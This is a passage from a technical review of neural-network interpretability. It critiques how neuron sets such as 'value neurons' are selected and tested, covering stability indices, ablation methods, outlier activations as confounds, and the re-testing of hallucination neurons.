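which is 0 on average for random sets and 1 for identical ones. For the base model and SimpleRL-Zoo, the index is 0.68 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.44 at $p = 0.99$. Relative to chance, the IoU rises from about twice the baseline to more than fifty times, which looks like growing agreement. The corrected index shows that agreement falls as the sets get smaller.

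With many repetitions, one can use the share $f_i$ of runs that select coordinate $i$. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, define stability over $M$ runs as

$$\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{M}{M-1} f_i(1-f_i)}{\frac{k}{N}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)},$$

where $k$ is the average set size. A coordinate that every run selects, or none does, adds nothing to the sum. For two sets of equal size, the formula reduces to Kuncheva's index. Both measures treat a swap between two nearly identical coordinates as a complete disagreement. Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*, showed that this underestimates stability when features are redundant, and proposed a version that takes their correlations into account.

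These corrections still assume that chance is uniform. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* argues for building a separate random baseline for each stability score. For value neurons, that baseline could come from the probes with shuffled outcomes.

None of these measures depends on the direction of an effect. The value-neuron ranking adds up absolute weights, so a coordinate could belong to both sets even if high values predicted success on one dataset and failure on the other. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) includes a check that would catch this. It uses one body of text to select the neurons that change most between two stages of training, then counts how many change in the same direction on another text. Neurons with no observable change on the second text count as failures. A Spearman correlation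 then compares the sizes of the changes on the two texts, using only the selected neurons so that thousands of irrelevant ones don't dominate the result.

### When the subspace recurs but the features do not

The signal itself can be stable even when the selected neurons overlap little, as research on sparse autoencoder features illustrates. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features.

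Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights, to study what happens to features that don't recur. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

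The directions of the unstable features were concentrated in a subspace of the activation space with fewer effective dimensions, and this subspace was similar from run to run. The main directions of the unstable features in one run accounted well for those in another, even though few individual features matched. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders often describe the same subspace with different sets of axes. However, the subspace's effective dimension is around 60% of the full space's, so identifying it doesn't locate a signal very precisely.

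Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Of these, 80 could point in any direction, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The 80 came back in nearly every run, but the 20 came back only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe points in a plane about equally well. This shows that a shared subspace can make features unstable, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

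Researchers studied whether learned features are stable between runs before they used sparse autoencoders. *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (2021) reports that, with enough training data, neural networks often learn subspaces that are stable between runs, although single features are not interpretable in isolation.

Value neurons differ in one respect, because they are fixed coordinates that a probe can't rotate. But redundancy could have a similar effect, letting two probes select different sets of 36 neurons and still make nearly the same predictions. Correlating the two probes' predictions on new questions would test this. A high correlation with a low IoU would show that the signal is reproducible even though its location changes.

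Single units can be more reproducible where the model has a privileged basis. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP, in Gemma 3 4B. Most of the features shared by two transcoders with different seeds corresponded to single MLP neurons. Even a transcoder with a million features had only 22,000 stable ones, close to 20,480, which is twice the number of neurons in the layer (one for each sign).

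### Stability and causal role

In GPT-2, stable features also contribute more to next-token prediction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the autoencoder's reconstruction and fed the result back into the model. Removing stable features worsened predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which roughly compensates for how rarely the unstable features are active. But a feature can be important for predicting text in general without being responsible for a particular behaviour.

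In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, presented at ICML 2026, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of both models together, to identify features that appeared specific to one of them. These features recurred across seeds, but in a paired test with $n = 100$, ablating them did not have a detectably more specific effect on the task than ablating random features of matched magnitude.

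A test of this size can miss modest effects. If the two ablations led to different outcomes on 10 of 100 problems, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a true difference of 5 points could easily go undetected.

Their controls give a stronger reason for caution. None of the 12 crosscoders trained on two identical sets of base-model activations produced any variant-specific features. When the two inputs came from separate halves of the base model's data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many of these features as in the real comparison, with similar stability across seeds. These features recurred because the inputs differed systematically, but they couldn't be the mechanism of anything learned in fine-tuning, since both inputs came from the base model.

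Instability doesn't rule out a causal role either. If a model's continuation depends on the sum of a hundred similar coordinates, two probes may select different ones, and overwriting either selection could change the answer. The hallucination neurons were only moderately stable, but Cavus and colleagues still measured a small drop in accuracy when they suppressed them.

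## Does the model itself use the selected neurons?

Pruning changes only the probe's inputs, so a sweep can show that 36 coordinates are enough for the probe even if the model never uses them to estimate its chances of success. The model may also depend heavily on a coordinate that the probe ignores, for example because the coordinate hardly varies between easy and hard questions.

Ablation directly tests whether the model uses the selected coordinates. The researcher overwrites them while the model is running, lets the later layers compute from the altered state, and compares the output with that of the intact model. If nothing changes, the model probably didn't need those coordinates, although other components can sometimes compensate for the loss. If the output gets worse, the coordinates mattered for something, but it is difficult to find out what they contributed.

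### What to write in place of a neuron

Zero ablation sets a neuron to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a collection of texts. Resampling ablation sets it to the value it took on some other text. The choice matters because ablation does damage in two ways, as Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama point out in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. It removes the information the neuron provided, and it pushes the model out of distribution by giving the later layers inputs unlike those they received in training. Only the first kind of damage reveals what the neuron carries.

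Suppose a coordinate $h$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across texts, and a later layer multiplies it by a weight $w$. The three methods change the product $wh$ by different amounts:

| Method | New value | Expected squared change | With $\mu = 40$, $\sigma = 2$, $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | $w^2(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$ | 1,604 |
| Mean | $\mu$ | $w^2\sigma^2$ | 4 |
| Resampling | Value from another text | $2w^2\sigma^2$ | 8 |

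All three remove the same information, because the new value no longer depends on the current text. But in this example, zeroing produces an expected squared change about 400 times as large as mean ablation does. Nearly all of the change from zeroing comes from removing a constant that carries no information about the text. The later layers were trained with that constant present, so they may malfunction without it.

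Zeroing some hidden-state coordinates enlarges the rest, because each block rescales the hidden state to a standard size before using it. If the zeroed coordinates made up three quarters of the state's squared length, the remaining ones would be twice as large as usual when the next block used them. Later blocks also keep adding to the zeroed coordinates, so zeroing them after layer 2 erases only what the model had written there by then.

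Mean ablation can also produce unusual inputs. A neuron that is near −5 on half of all texts and near +5 on the other half has a mean of 0, a value it almost never takes. For such cases, Pochinkov and colleagues propose peak ablation, which uses the neuron's most common value. Resampling uses only values that occur on real texts, but they may be inconsistent with the rest of the hidden state. If a neuron helps to mark the language of the text, resampling may give it a value typical of French while the model processes an English sentence.

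Pochinkov and colleagues compared the methods by ablating randomly chosen entries of the attention heads' outputs. The table shows how often three models predicted the right token, in per cent, with half of the entries ablated:

| Model | Intact | Zero | Mean | Peak | Resampling from random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.05 | 41.77 | 42.39 | 44.54 | 27.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.05 | 48.03 | 49.71 | 51.30 | 26.10 |
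| RoBERTa Large | 73.04 | 48.69 | 51.10 | 52.55 | 24.83 |

Zero and mean ablation gave similar results because most of these entries average about zero, which makes the two methods nearly the same. Resampling did by far the most damage, but here the replacement values came from meaningless strings of tokens. Researchers more often take them from a similar prompt, which should do less damage. No method was best in every case. With 90% of the entries ablated in RoBERTa, zeroing did the least damage of the three constant replacements and peak ablation did the most.

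### When the choice reverses the conclusion

Results for random neurons are only averages, and the methods can disagree completely about a particular component. A 2026 test on Google's Gemma-2-2B targeted a sparse-autoencoder feature in layer 12 that becomes active when a word or phrase appears for the second time. Zeroing attention head 3 in that layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, while zeroing head 6 cut it by 12%. But replacing head 3's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%, so the zeroing result is not enough to show that head 3 drives the feature.

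Under mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the feature by more than about 14%, so the apparent link between one head and one feature disappeared. The feature probably depended on head 3's constant contribution rather than on anything the head computed from the particular text. Several heads could also contribute to the feature, or compensate for one another when one is ablated. In the same test, a second feature fell by about 30% when head 6 was ablated, whichever method was used, so that link is more credible. These figures come from one layer and artificial prompts, but they show that a large effect under zero ablation can vanish under another method.

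Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) nevertheless preferred zeroing in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, a study of models that score responses by how much people would like them. They tried both methods on MLP neurons and decided against mean ablation because its effects varied much more from model to model.

Stable results are easier to compare, but stability doesn't show that a method measures the right thing, since zeroing could push every model out of distribution in the same way. Tanwar and Atanasova picked the neurons with the highest average activation. Mean ablation keeps that average and zeroing removes it, so the two methods were bound to differ. Zero is a natural "off" value for an MLP neuron. The value neurons are hidden-state coordinates, which have no natural off value, so the case for zeroing them is weaker.

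### Zeroing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of value neurons, about 36 coordinates, in one layer at a time of the 7B SimpleRL-Zoo model. As a control, they zeroed 1% of the coordinates at random. The intact model answers 75.2% of MATH500 correctly. The accuracies after ablation, in per cent, were:

| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 |
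| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 |

With 500 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 75% is about 1.9 points. Ablating random neurons changed accuracy by no more than that, while zeroing value neurons lowered it by 38 to 74 points. With the value neurons in layer 5 zeroed, the model answered only 6 of the 500 questions correctly.

Random coordinates are an easy standard to beat, so Xu and colleagues added three more selections of the same size. One came from a probe trained to predict the next token. The other two ranked coordinates by weight magnitude and by Wanda's combination of weights and activations. Averaged over the four layers, the results were:

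| Neurons zeroed | Accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probe | 76.4 | +1.2 |
| Random | 74.6 | −0.6 |
| Weight magnitude | 71.6 | −3.6 |
| Wanda | 65.8 | −9.4 |
| Value neurons | 20.3 | −54.9 |

Ablating the value neurons did nearly six times as much damage as ablating the next most harmful set. In a further control, it also did more damage than ablating coordinates chosen for their unusually large activations. The model almost certainly depends on something in these 36 coordinates.

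Zeroing the coordinates that the next-token probe relied on most left the language model's accuracy unchanged, even though the model and the probe both predict the next token. The model may hold the same information elsewhere, or it may compute its prediction from other coordinates. Either way, a high rank in a probe doesn't make a coordinate important to the model. So a probe's selection of the value neurons doesn't by itself explain why they are important to the model.

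Zeroing just a few of the 36 value neurons may cause all the damage. Suppose that five of a layer's 3,584 coordinates are indispensable. A random 1% would miss all five about 95% of the time, and four random sets, one for each layer, would all miss them about 82% of the time. The random controls would then look harmless even though the value neurons as a group were not unusually important. Zeroing the 36 coordinates one by one, or in two halves, would show whether the effect comes from the whole set or from one or two of its members.

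The size of the losses also raises doubt. A model that had lost only its estimate of how well it was doing should still solve easy problems. An accuracy of 1.2% suggests instead that the model can no longer write a coherent solution. Xu and colleagues caution that the experiment isn't conclusive causal evidence.

### A small chance of error at every token

Xu and colleagues repeated the ablation on four other benchmarks to test whether the damage is specific to reasoning. PopQA and EntityQuestions contain short factual questions about people, places and works.

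| Benchmark | Type of question | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | −40.2 |
| ARC | Multiple-choice science | −16.0 |
| PopQA | Factual recall | +3.6 |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | −3.0 |

The pattern suggests that the model uses value neurons for reasoning and can recall facts without them. But the difference between benchmarks could also come from answer length, because word problems require a worked solution and factual questions require only a few words.

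Length can produce such a pattern by itself. Suppose, as a constructed example, that ablation gives every token a probability $q$ of containing a fatal error, whatever the task. An answer of $n$ tokens then survives with probability

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If $q$ is 0.2%, 99% of 5-token answers remain intact but only 37% of 500-token answers do. A researcher would see almost no effect on factual recall and a large drop in mathematics, even though the damage per token is the same.

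The formula can also be solved for solution length. In layer 2, the model kept 49% of its MATH500 accuracy (37.0 out of 75.2) and 57% of its GSM8K accuracy (52.8 out of 93.0). With $q$ at 0.2%, the solutions would be about 350 and 280 tokens long. On ARC, where accuracy fell from 82.2% to 66.2%, they would be about 110 tokens long, or 160 if a derailed answer still has a one-in-four chance of being right. These lengths are plausible for worked answers, and comparing them with the real ones would be an easy check.

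Small changes in the error rate are also enough to explain the differences between layers. If MATH500 solutions are 350 tokens long, the fall in accuracy to 1.2% in layer 5 requires an error rate of about 1.2% per token. At that rate, 94% of 5-token answers would still contain no errors.

The example shows that the pattern across benchmarks is not evidence that the coordinates have a special role in reasoning, since coordinates that merely help the model write fluent text would produce the same pattern. The example leaves out the fact that a model can recover from a mistake, and it doesn't explain why zeroing these coordinates causes more errors than zeroing others.

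The settings for generating answers make such errors more likely. Xu and colleagues dropped the least likely candidates for each token and sampled from the rest at a temperature of 1.0, which means at random in proportion to their probabilities. If ablation spreads the probabilities slightly more evenly, the model will pick unlikely tokens more often. Always taking the most likely token would remove this source of error and show how much of the loss remained.

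The small changes on the factual benchmarks are also less informative than they look. The accuracies for MATH500, GSM8K and ARC are all multiples of 0.2, which fits 500 questions each. With 500 questions, the standard error of a change in accuracy can be as high as 3.2 points, so neither +3.6 nor −3.0 is clearly different from zero, and neither rules out a real loss of a few points. A large proportional loss would also be only a few points if the model's initial accuracy was low. On ARC, the model lost about a fifth of its correct answers. If it started at 20% on PopQA, the same proportional loss would lower its accuracy by only 4 points.

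### Separating reasoning from length

The benchmarks cover two of the four combinations of task and length:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall or copying | PopQA and EntityQuestions: little change | Missing |
| Reasoning | Missing | MATH500 and GSM8K: large losses |

A researcher could fill the upper right cell by asking the model to copy a 500-token passage or write a long list of facts, and the lower left by asking it to choose between two answers to a small reasoning problem with its next token. If the value neurons serve reasoning, zeroing them should make the short reasoning answers less accurate but leave the copying intact. If the length explanation is right, zeroing them should harm the copying more.

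Text quality needs a separate measurement. One way is to give the ablated model existing text and measure how well it predicts each next token. Its mistakes can't accumulate because it predicts each token from the original text, not from its own earlier predictions. If prediction error rose by a similar amount on encyclopedia articles and mathematical solutions, that would suggest general damage to the model.

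It would also help to separate failures of reasoning, such as a false step in a coherent argument, from the other wrong answers. The other wrong answers include responses that repeat one phrase until they reach the 16,000-token limit and correct solutions that leave out the box in which the prompt asks for the final answer.

Reward models avoid the problem of length because they output a single score instead of text. Tanwar and Atanasova trained some to prefer helpful responses and others to prefer harmless ones, then zeroed the 10% of neurons most active on each model's own kind of data. In the models trained for harmlessness, accuracy fell by an average of 12 points on harmlessness tasks and rose slightly on helpfulness tasks. In the models trained for helpfulness, it fell by 7 points on helpfulness tasks and rose by about 5 on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each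 group of neurons promotes its own objective and inhibits the other.

Many of the gains after ablation occurred where a model had been doing worse than chance, so they are not good evidence against general damage, even when combined with losses on another task. The harmless models, for example, picked the right response in only 5.8% of cases where a harmless request sounded dangerous. On a task with two options, making the scores more random moves accuracy toward 50%, whether it starts above or below. Accuracy moved this way in 33 of the 34 results for these two kinds of model on RewardBench, a benchmark made up of pairs of responses. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that the scores shrank toward zero after ablation. The neurons clearly contribute to the scores, but a general weakening of the scores would explain most of the apparent inhibition.

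### Moving the value up and down

Even if zeroing the coordinates impaired only reasoning, that wouldn't show that they matter because they carry value. They might hold intermediate results or encode which step the model has reached. Zeroing can't distinguish these roles because its effect on the represented value is unclear. Setting 36 coordinates to zero might correspond to a high expectation of success, a low one, or a state that never occurs.

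A better test would shift the coordinates, within their normal range, in the direction that raises the value probe's output, and then in the opposite direction. If the model uses them as an estimate of success, the first shift should make it more confident and the second less confident. Shifts of the same size in random directions should have neither effect. Radford and colleagues had this kind of evidence for the sentiment neuron, since fixing it at opposite values produced reviews with opposite sentiment. Xu and colleagues call this kind of steering a natural next step.

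One existing measure of the model's confidence is a prompt that asks it to rate its chance of answering correctly from 0 to 1 without solving the problem. The reply is only a few tokens long, so errors have little chance to accumulate. But stated confidence predicted success little better than chance on average, so the model may have an internal estimate that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Behaviour would provide a second measure. Lowering the estimate might make the model check its work more often or abandon an approach sooner, and raising it should have the opposite effect.

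### The link to the dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues also used ablation to argue that the value neurons influence the dopamine neurons. In the 14B Qwen model, they zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers and followed coordinate 1,517 of layer 5, their main example of a dopamine neuron, through an answer to a MATH500 problem. Its peaks and troughs moved, while zeroing a random 20% changed the curve only slightly. They conclude that the two groups are closely related, and that disrupting "a small subset of value neurons" impairs the dopamine neurons' predictions.

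A fifth of the coordinates is twenty times the share that was enough to ruin the 7B model's mathematics. Damage on that scale would probably alter the activity of many coordinates in later layers, including ones unrelated to prediction errors. The natural control would be to count how many ordinary coordinates changed as much as coordinate 1,517 did.

The residual stream suggests an even simpler explanation. Coordinate 1,517 after layer 5 is the sum of everything the model has written to that coordinate so far. If the same coordinate was among the top 20% in an earlier layer, the ablation deleted part of the curve directly, without one neuron influencing another.

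The evidence is a curve for one coordinate, which Xu and colleagues had picked with their early selection rule. A change in the curve also doesn't show that the coordinate tracks TD errors less well. Showing that would require correlating the coordinate with measured TD errors across many answers, before and after ablation.

Such an experiment could also test a more specific prediction of the theory. TD errors are changes in value, so raising the value neurons' activations during only one paragraph should raise the activations of true dopamine neurons in that paragraph and lower them in the next.

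## Could the selected neurons simply be the ones with very large activations?

Some coordinates of a hidden state have activations hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, and zeroing just a few of them can make a trained model collapse. If the 36 value neurons in a layer included coordinates the model depends on in this way, zeroing the set would ruin its performance on mathematics whether or not the set carried state value. Xu and colleagues tested this explanation in one layer but still list overlap with large-activation coordinates as a possible confound.

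### Four kinds of outlier

Researchers distinguish four kinds of outlier. A massive activation is one number at one token, a rogue dimension is a whole coordinate, a super weight is a single trained weight, and an attention sink is a token.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as one that exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, the largest reaches about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. A short text produces at most four, all in coordinates 1,415 and 2,533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly after layer 2, persist until layer 30, and hardly change from text to text.

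When Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed these few numbers in the layer where they first appear, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, became infinite, and its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same numbers to their means left accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore depends on them as constants, although they carry almost no information about the particular text. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) that other design choices suppress massive activations without making a model worse at predicting text.

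Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive a large share of attention from later tokens regardless of their meaning. They are often the same tokens that have massive activations. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, sinks bias some attention heads toward nearby words, and a suitable design can also suppress them without harm. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues weakened the sink in a trained model, Llama-3.2-1B, by overwriting one input to an early MLP. The first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 89% to about 46%. They measured only attention, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse the model's answers would be.

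*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found rogue dimensions, coordinates with averages far from zero and unusually high variance, in four older models, including GPT-2 and BERT. In later layers, between one and five of them dominate cosine similarity, a standard measure of whether two hidden states point in the same direction. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average about −0.08. Rogue dimensions correlate strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation, but their function is unclear. Zeroing coordinates one at a time showed that the ones that dominate similarity don't dominate the model's predictions.

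A related group of coordinates in the last layer does have a known function. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) looked for coordinates with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Zeroing the 38 they found in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.9% to 32.2%. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.1 points. When they kept only the 38 and zeroed the rest, the model mostly predicted very common tokens, such as "the" and commas. In most of the eight models, these coordinates boost frequent tokens, though in two of them zeroing the outliers lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

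Most of these last-layer outliers aren't outliers in earlier layers, so they don't explain the value neurons in layers 2 to 5. But they show that a set of under 1% of the coordinates can be far more important than a random set without carrying an estimate of success.

Super weights are individual weights, mostly in the matrices that project MLP neurons back to the hidden state. Yu and colleagues, who named them, traced massive activations back to them. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) zeroed the published super weights in five models, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all of them. In OLMo-7B it rose about 4,400-fold, yet accuracy on easy multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can apparently still rank four answers after it has lost the ability to write. The value neurons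 produced a similar contrast between long and short answers.

Subramanian and colleagues instead zeroed the weights with the largest magnitudes in five other models, including a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. This had no measurable effect, so magnitude alone doesn't identify a super weight.

### How size could explain both results

Xu and colleagues trained the value probe on raw hidden states. A coordinate that varies over a wide range can change such a probe's prediction even if its weight is small, and it may also rank high, depending on how training goes. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that some activations in Google's Gemma-3 models exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format.

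A coordinate with a large spread can also predict success without representing state value. Rogue dimensions correlate with position, and at $s_0$ the position of the last token is the length of the prompt. Question length is a fair predictor of success. Rogue dimensions may correlate less with position in Qwen, which uses position only inside its attention blocks, than in GPT-2 and BERT, which add a position signal to the hidden state. Correlating each of the 36 value neurons with question length would show whether they track it.

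Zeroing the same coordinate can then damage the model by enlarging all the others when the next block normalises the hidden state $h$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

If the zeroed coordinates made up a share $f$ of the squared length, every other coordinate becomes larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-f}}.$$

For $f = 0.1$ the increase is only 5%, but it is much larger with massive activations. Suppose a token in LLaMA2-7B has massive activations of 2,557 and −1,507, and its other 4,094 coordinates all have size 0.5. The vector's length is then about 2,970, so normalisation shrinks each ordinary coordinate to about 0.01. Zeroing the two massive activations reduces the length to 32, and each ordinary coordinate becomes 1.0 after normalisation, about 93 times larger than before. The later blocks never received inputs like these for that token in training.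 Setting the two activations to their means would have left the length almost unchanged.

Such a disturbance can harm nearly everything the model does, and it is most likely to cause an error in long answers. The zeroed set would then look predictive and necessary, although neither result would depend on state value.

*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a single dominant coordinate in LLaDA-8B, a model that refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing from left to right. Without this coordinate, LLaDA repeats the same tokens endlessly, whatever the prompt. Removing the largest coordinate of Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, reduced accuracy only slightly on a small sample of GSM8K questions. So we can't tell from a coordinate's size how much a particular model depends on it.

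Rogue dimensions are more likely to cause this confound than massive activations. The value probe reads the last token of the question and the tokens of the answer, while massive activations occur mainly at the first token of the text. A coordinate that is massive only at that first token has ordinary values at the tokens the probe reads, so its size can't raise its rank. Rogue dimensions are large at most tokens, including the ones the probe reads.

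### The control in layer 2

Xu and colleagues zeroed each kind of outlier in layer 2 of the 7B SimpleRL-Zoo model and compared the damage with that from zeroing the value neurons. The changes in accuracy, in points, were:

| Zeroed | MATH500 | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massive activations | +0.8 | −1.4 | +0.8 |
| Super weights | −0.6 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Attention sink | −2.0 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Rogue dimensions | −9.4 | −11.4 | −2.4 |
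| Value neurons | −38.2 | −40.2 | −16.0 |

Removing the value neurons lowered MATH500 accuracy about four times as much as removing the rogue dimensions, the most harmful of the four controls. So in this layer, none of the outlier sets that Xu and colleagues chose can alone account for the whole drop.

The result for massive activations is less informative, because the coordinates were zeroed before those activations appear. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the massive activations of Qwen2.5-7B, the base of this model, to the MLPs in layers 4 and 5. Before those layers, the affected tokens have activations of ordinary size. Zeroing the coordinates after layer 2 therefore removed only ordinary values, and the later MLPs could still add the large ones. We would expect a change as small as +0.8 even if the model depended heavily on massive activations from layer 4 onward. For the same reason,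 deleting massive activations can't explain the 38.2 points lost by zeroing the value neurons in layer 2.

The loss could still come from preventing them from forming later. Mao and colleagues found that a single input to an early MLP can trigger massive activations. In Llama-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894, which was 8.8 at the first token in one example, while every other coordinate stayed below 2. Each neuron in these MLPs multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. When one input $x$ becomes large, both sums grow in proportion to it, and the MLP's output approaches

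$$y \approx x^2\,y^*,$$

where $y^*$ is a fixed vector that depends only on the MLP's weights. For coordinate 894, nearly all of $y^*$ is in a few coordinates, so the output there becomes massive, reaching about 400.

The triggering coordinate is not massive, so a control that zeroes only massive activations would miss it. Mao and colleagues found one in each of six models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B, but didn't test the 7B version. Zeroing this coordinate may not be enough to stop the process. In Llama-3.2-1B, the attention sink stayed intact with the coordinate at zero and collapsed only when its value fell to about −7.5. They found the coordinate by averaging the MLP's inputs over a few short sequences of random tokens and picking the coordinate that differed most between the first token and the second. A researcher could use this method to check whether the coordinate is among the 36 value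 neurons.

The rogue dimensions are a more useful comparison. With 500 questions per benchmark, their losses on MATH500 and GSM8K are too large to be due to chance. As with the value neurons, the damage is much greater for worked mathematical solutions than for multiple-choice answers. Rogue dimensions are defined without reference to success, so this is further evidence that the pattern across benchmarks doesn't require a reward signal.

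Normalisation may explain why zeroing rogue dimensions did more harm here than in the original experiments. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed each coordinate just after a normalisation step, so the others kept their size at that point. Zeroing coordinates in the hidden state also makes the next normalisation enlarge the rest. The models also differ, so normalisation is only one possible reason.

Xu and colleagues don't say how many coordinates each control set contained or how they selected them. If they zeroed five rogue dimensions, the MATH500 score fell by 1.9 points per coordinate, compared with 1.1 for the value neurons. Super weights and attention sinks aren't coordinates, so the results for them depend on how Xu and colleagues chose what to zero. If they took the largest weights as the super weights, they used a rule that already failed to find any in a smaller Qwen model. They also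 don't report how many value neurons are rogue dimensions, which would be the most direct measure of the overlap.

The outlier controls cover only layer 2, and the other ablations suggest that results can change quickly from layer to layer. Ablating the neurons selected by Wanda, which depends partly on activation size, lowered the MATH500 score by 0.4 points in layer 2 but by 27.0 in layer 3. Large activations could therefore explain part of the 61.6-point drop from ablating the value neurons in layer 3. In layer 5, however, ablating Wanda's selection lowered the score by only 1.8 points, while ablating the value neurons lowered it by 74.0, so activation size, at least as Wanda measures it, doesn't explain the largest drop.

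### Matching coordinates by size

A stronger control would compare the value neurons with other coordinates of the same size. For each of the 36, a researcher would find an unselected coordinate in the same layer with nearly the same mean and standard deviation, then zero the 36 matches together. If this caused a 35-point loss in layer 2, size would explain nearly all of the 38.2-point loss there. If zeroing each of several matched sets caused only a 2-point loss, size would explain very little of the 38.2 points.

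The matching has to treat the first token separately, because averages over a long text hide massive activations. A coordinate that reaches 2,557 at the first of 4,096 tokens and stays near 0.5 everywhere else has an average size of only 1.1, so it would look like a good match for an ordinary coordinate.

The largest value neurons may have no match among the unselected coordinates. If a value neuron has a typical size of 40 and no unselected coordinate exceeds 12, the researcher could zero a group of smaller coordinates with the same total squared size, such as sixteen of size 10. This reproduces the effect on normalisation but removes more information, so the control may do too much damage. The researcher could also zero only the value neurons that have a match and report how many were left out.

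Mean ablation would be a useful addition. Fixing the 36 neurons at their means should still affect the model's behaviour if it uses them as a changing estimate of success, but should do almost no harm if it uses them only as constants. For comparison, fixing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B at their means did no harm.

A researcher can also match the control on general damage instead of activation size. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong et al., 2026) compared ablating a small group of neurons with a control ablation matched on perplexity. The control did more harm on non-grammatical benchmarks, while ablating the selected neurons did more harm to syntax, so general damage couldn't explain both results. To test the value neurons this way, a researcher would zero unselected coordinates until perplexity on encyclopedia articles rose as much as it did from zeroing the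 value neurons, then compare the drops in mathematics performance.

### Normalising before training the probe

Standardising each coordinate before training the value probe would keep scale from influencing the selection. Timkey and van Schijndel showed that rogue dimensions can obscure the information carried by the other coordinates. After standardisation, the similarity between hidden states agreed better with human judgments of word similarity.

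A new sweep on the standardised inputs would give a new top 36. If it included most of the original value neurons, their scale probably wasn't the reason the first probe selected them. If it didn't but the AUC stayed the same, the original list would depend on the units of the model's activations. But standardising also magnifies coordinates that barely vary, and a probe trained on 400 questions may fit the noise in them.

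This procedure corrects only the selection. The new top 36 can still include large coordinates, and zeroing them would still rescale the rest of the hidden state, so the new set would need the same size-matched comparison as the old one.

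## What happened when published neuron sets were tested again?

Researchers have run several checks on hallucination neurons that they have not yet run on value neurons. Gao, Chen and colleagues reported in *H-Neurons* (December 2025) that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's MLP neurons can predict whether the model will hallucinate, meaning give a plausible but false answer. They also found that scaling these neurons up makes the model more likely to go along with false premises and harmful requests. Two groups re-tested the neurons within a year, and their intervention results seem to disagree.

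### How the hallucination neurons were found

Gao and colleagues started with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Each model answered every question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, rather than with a reply such as "I don't know". They then used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that contained the answer, such as a name or a date.

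For each token $t$, they measured how strongly each MLP neuron contributed to the output of its block. If neuron $j$ alone would write the vector $h_t^{(j)}$ and all the neurons in the block together write $h_t$, the neuron's score is

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert}.$$

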